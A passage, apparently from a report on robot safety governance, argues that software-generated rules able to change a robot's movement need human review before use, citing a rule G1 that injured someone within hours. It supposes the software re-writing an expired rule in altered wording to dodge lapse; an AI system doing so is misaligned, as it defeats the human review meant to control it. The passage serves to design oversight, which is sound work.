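Temporary rules do well in the table because good ones take effect immediately and people remove most bad ones within a week. But if bad rules are more dangerous, and each causes one incident every five days, temporary use with an attentive reviewer leads to about 23 incidents, compared with about 13 for a one-day review before use. G1 injured someone within seven hours, so its expiry date did not prevent the injury.

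Whether a person must review a rule before it takes effect should therefore depend on what the rule can make the robot do. A temporary rule could take effect without individual review if the robot can obey it by slowing down or taking another route that assessors have already approved, and if automatic checks show that the robot won't become trapped. Assessors would have to approve those limits in advance, as they would in a change control plan. A person should first review any rule that would become permanent or that can make the robot reverse, enter a new area or behave differently during a handover.

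The software also needs to be kept from repeatedly renewing expired rules. If nobody confirms G1, the software might write it again a minute after it lapses, perhaps in slightly different words. Each record should link to earlier versions of the same rule, and a second attempt should wait for a person's decision.
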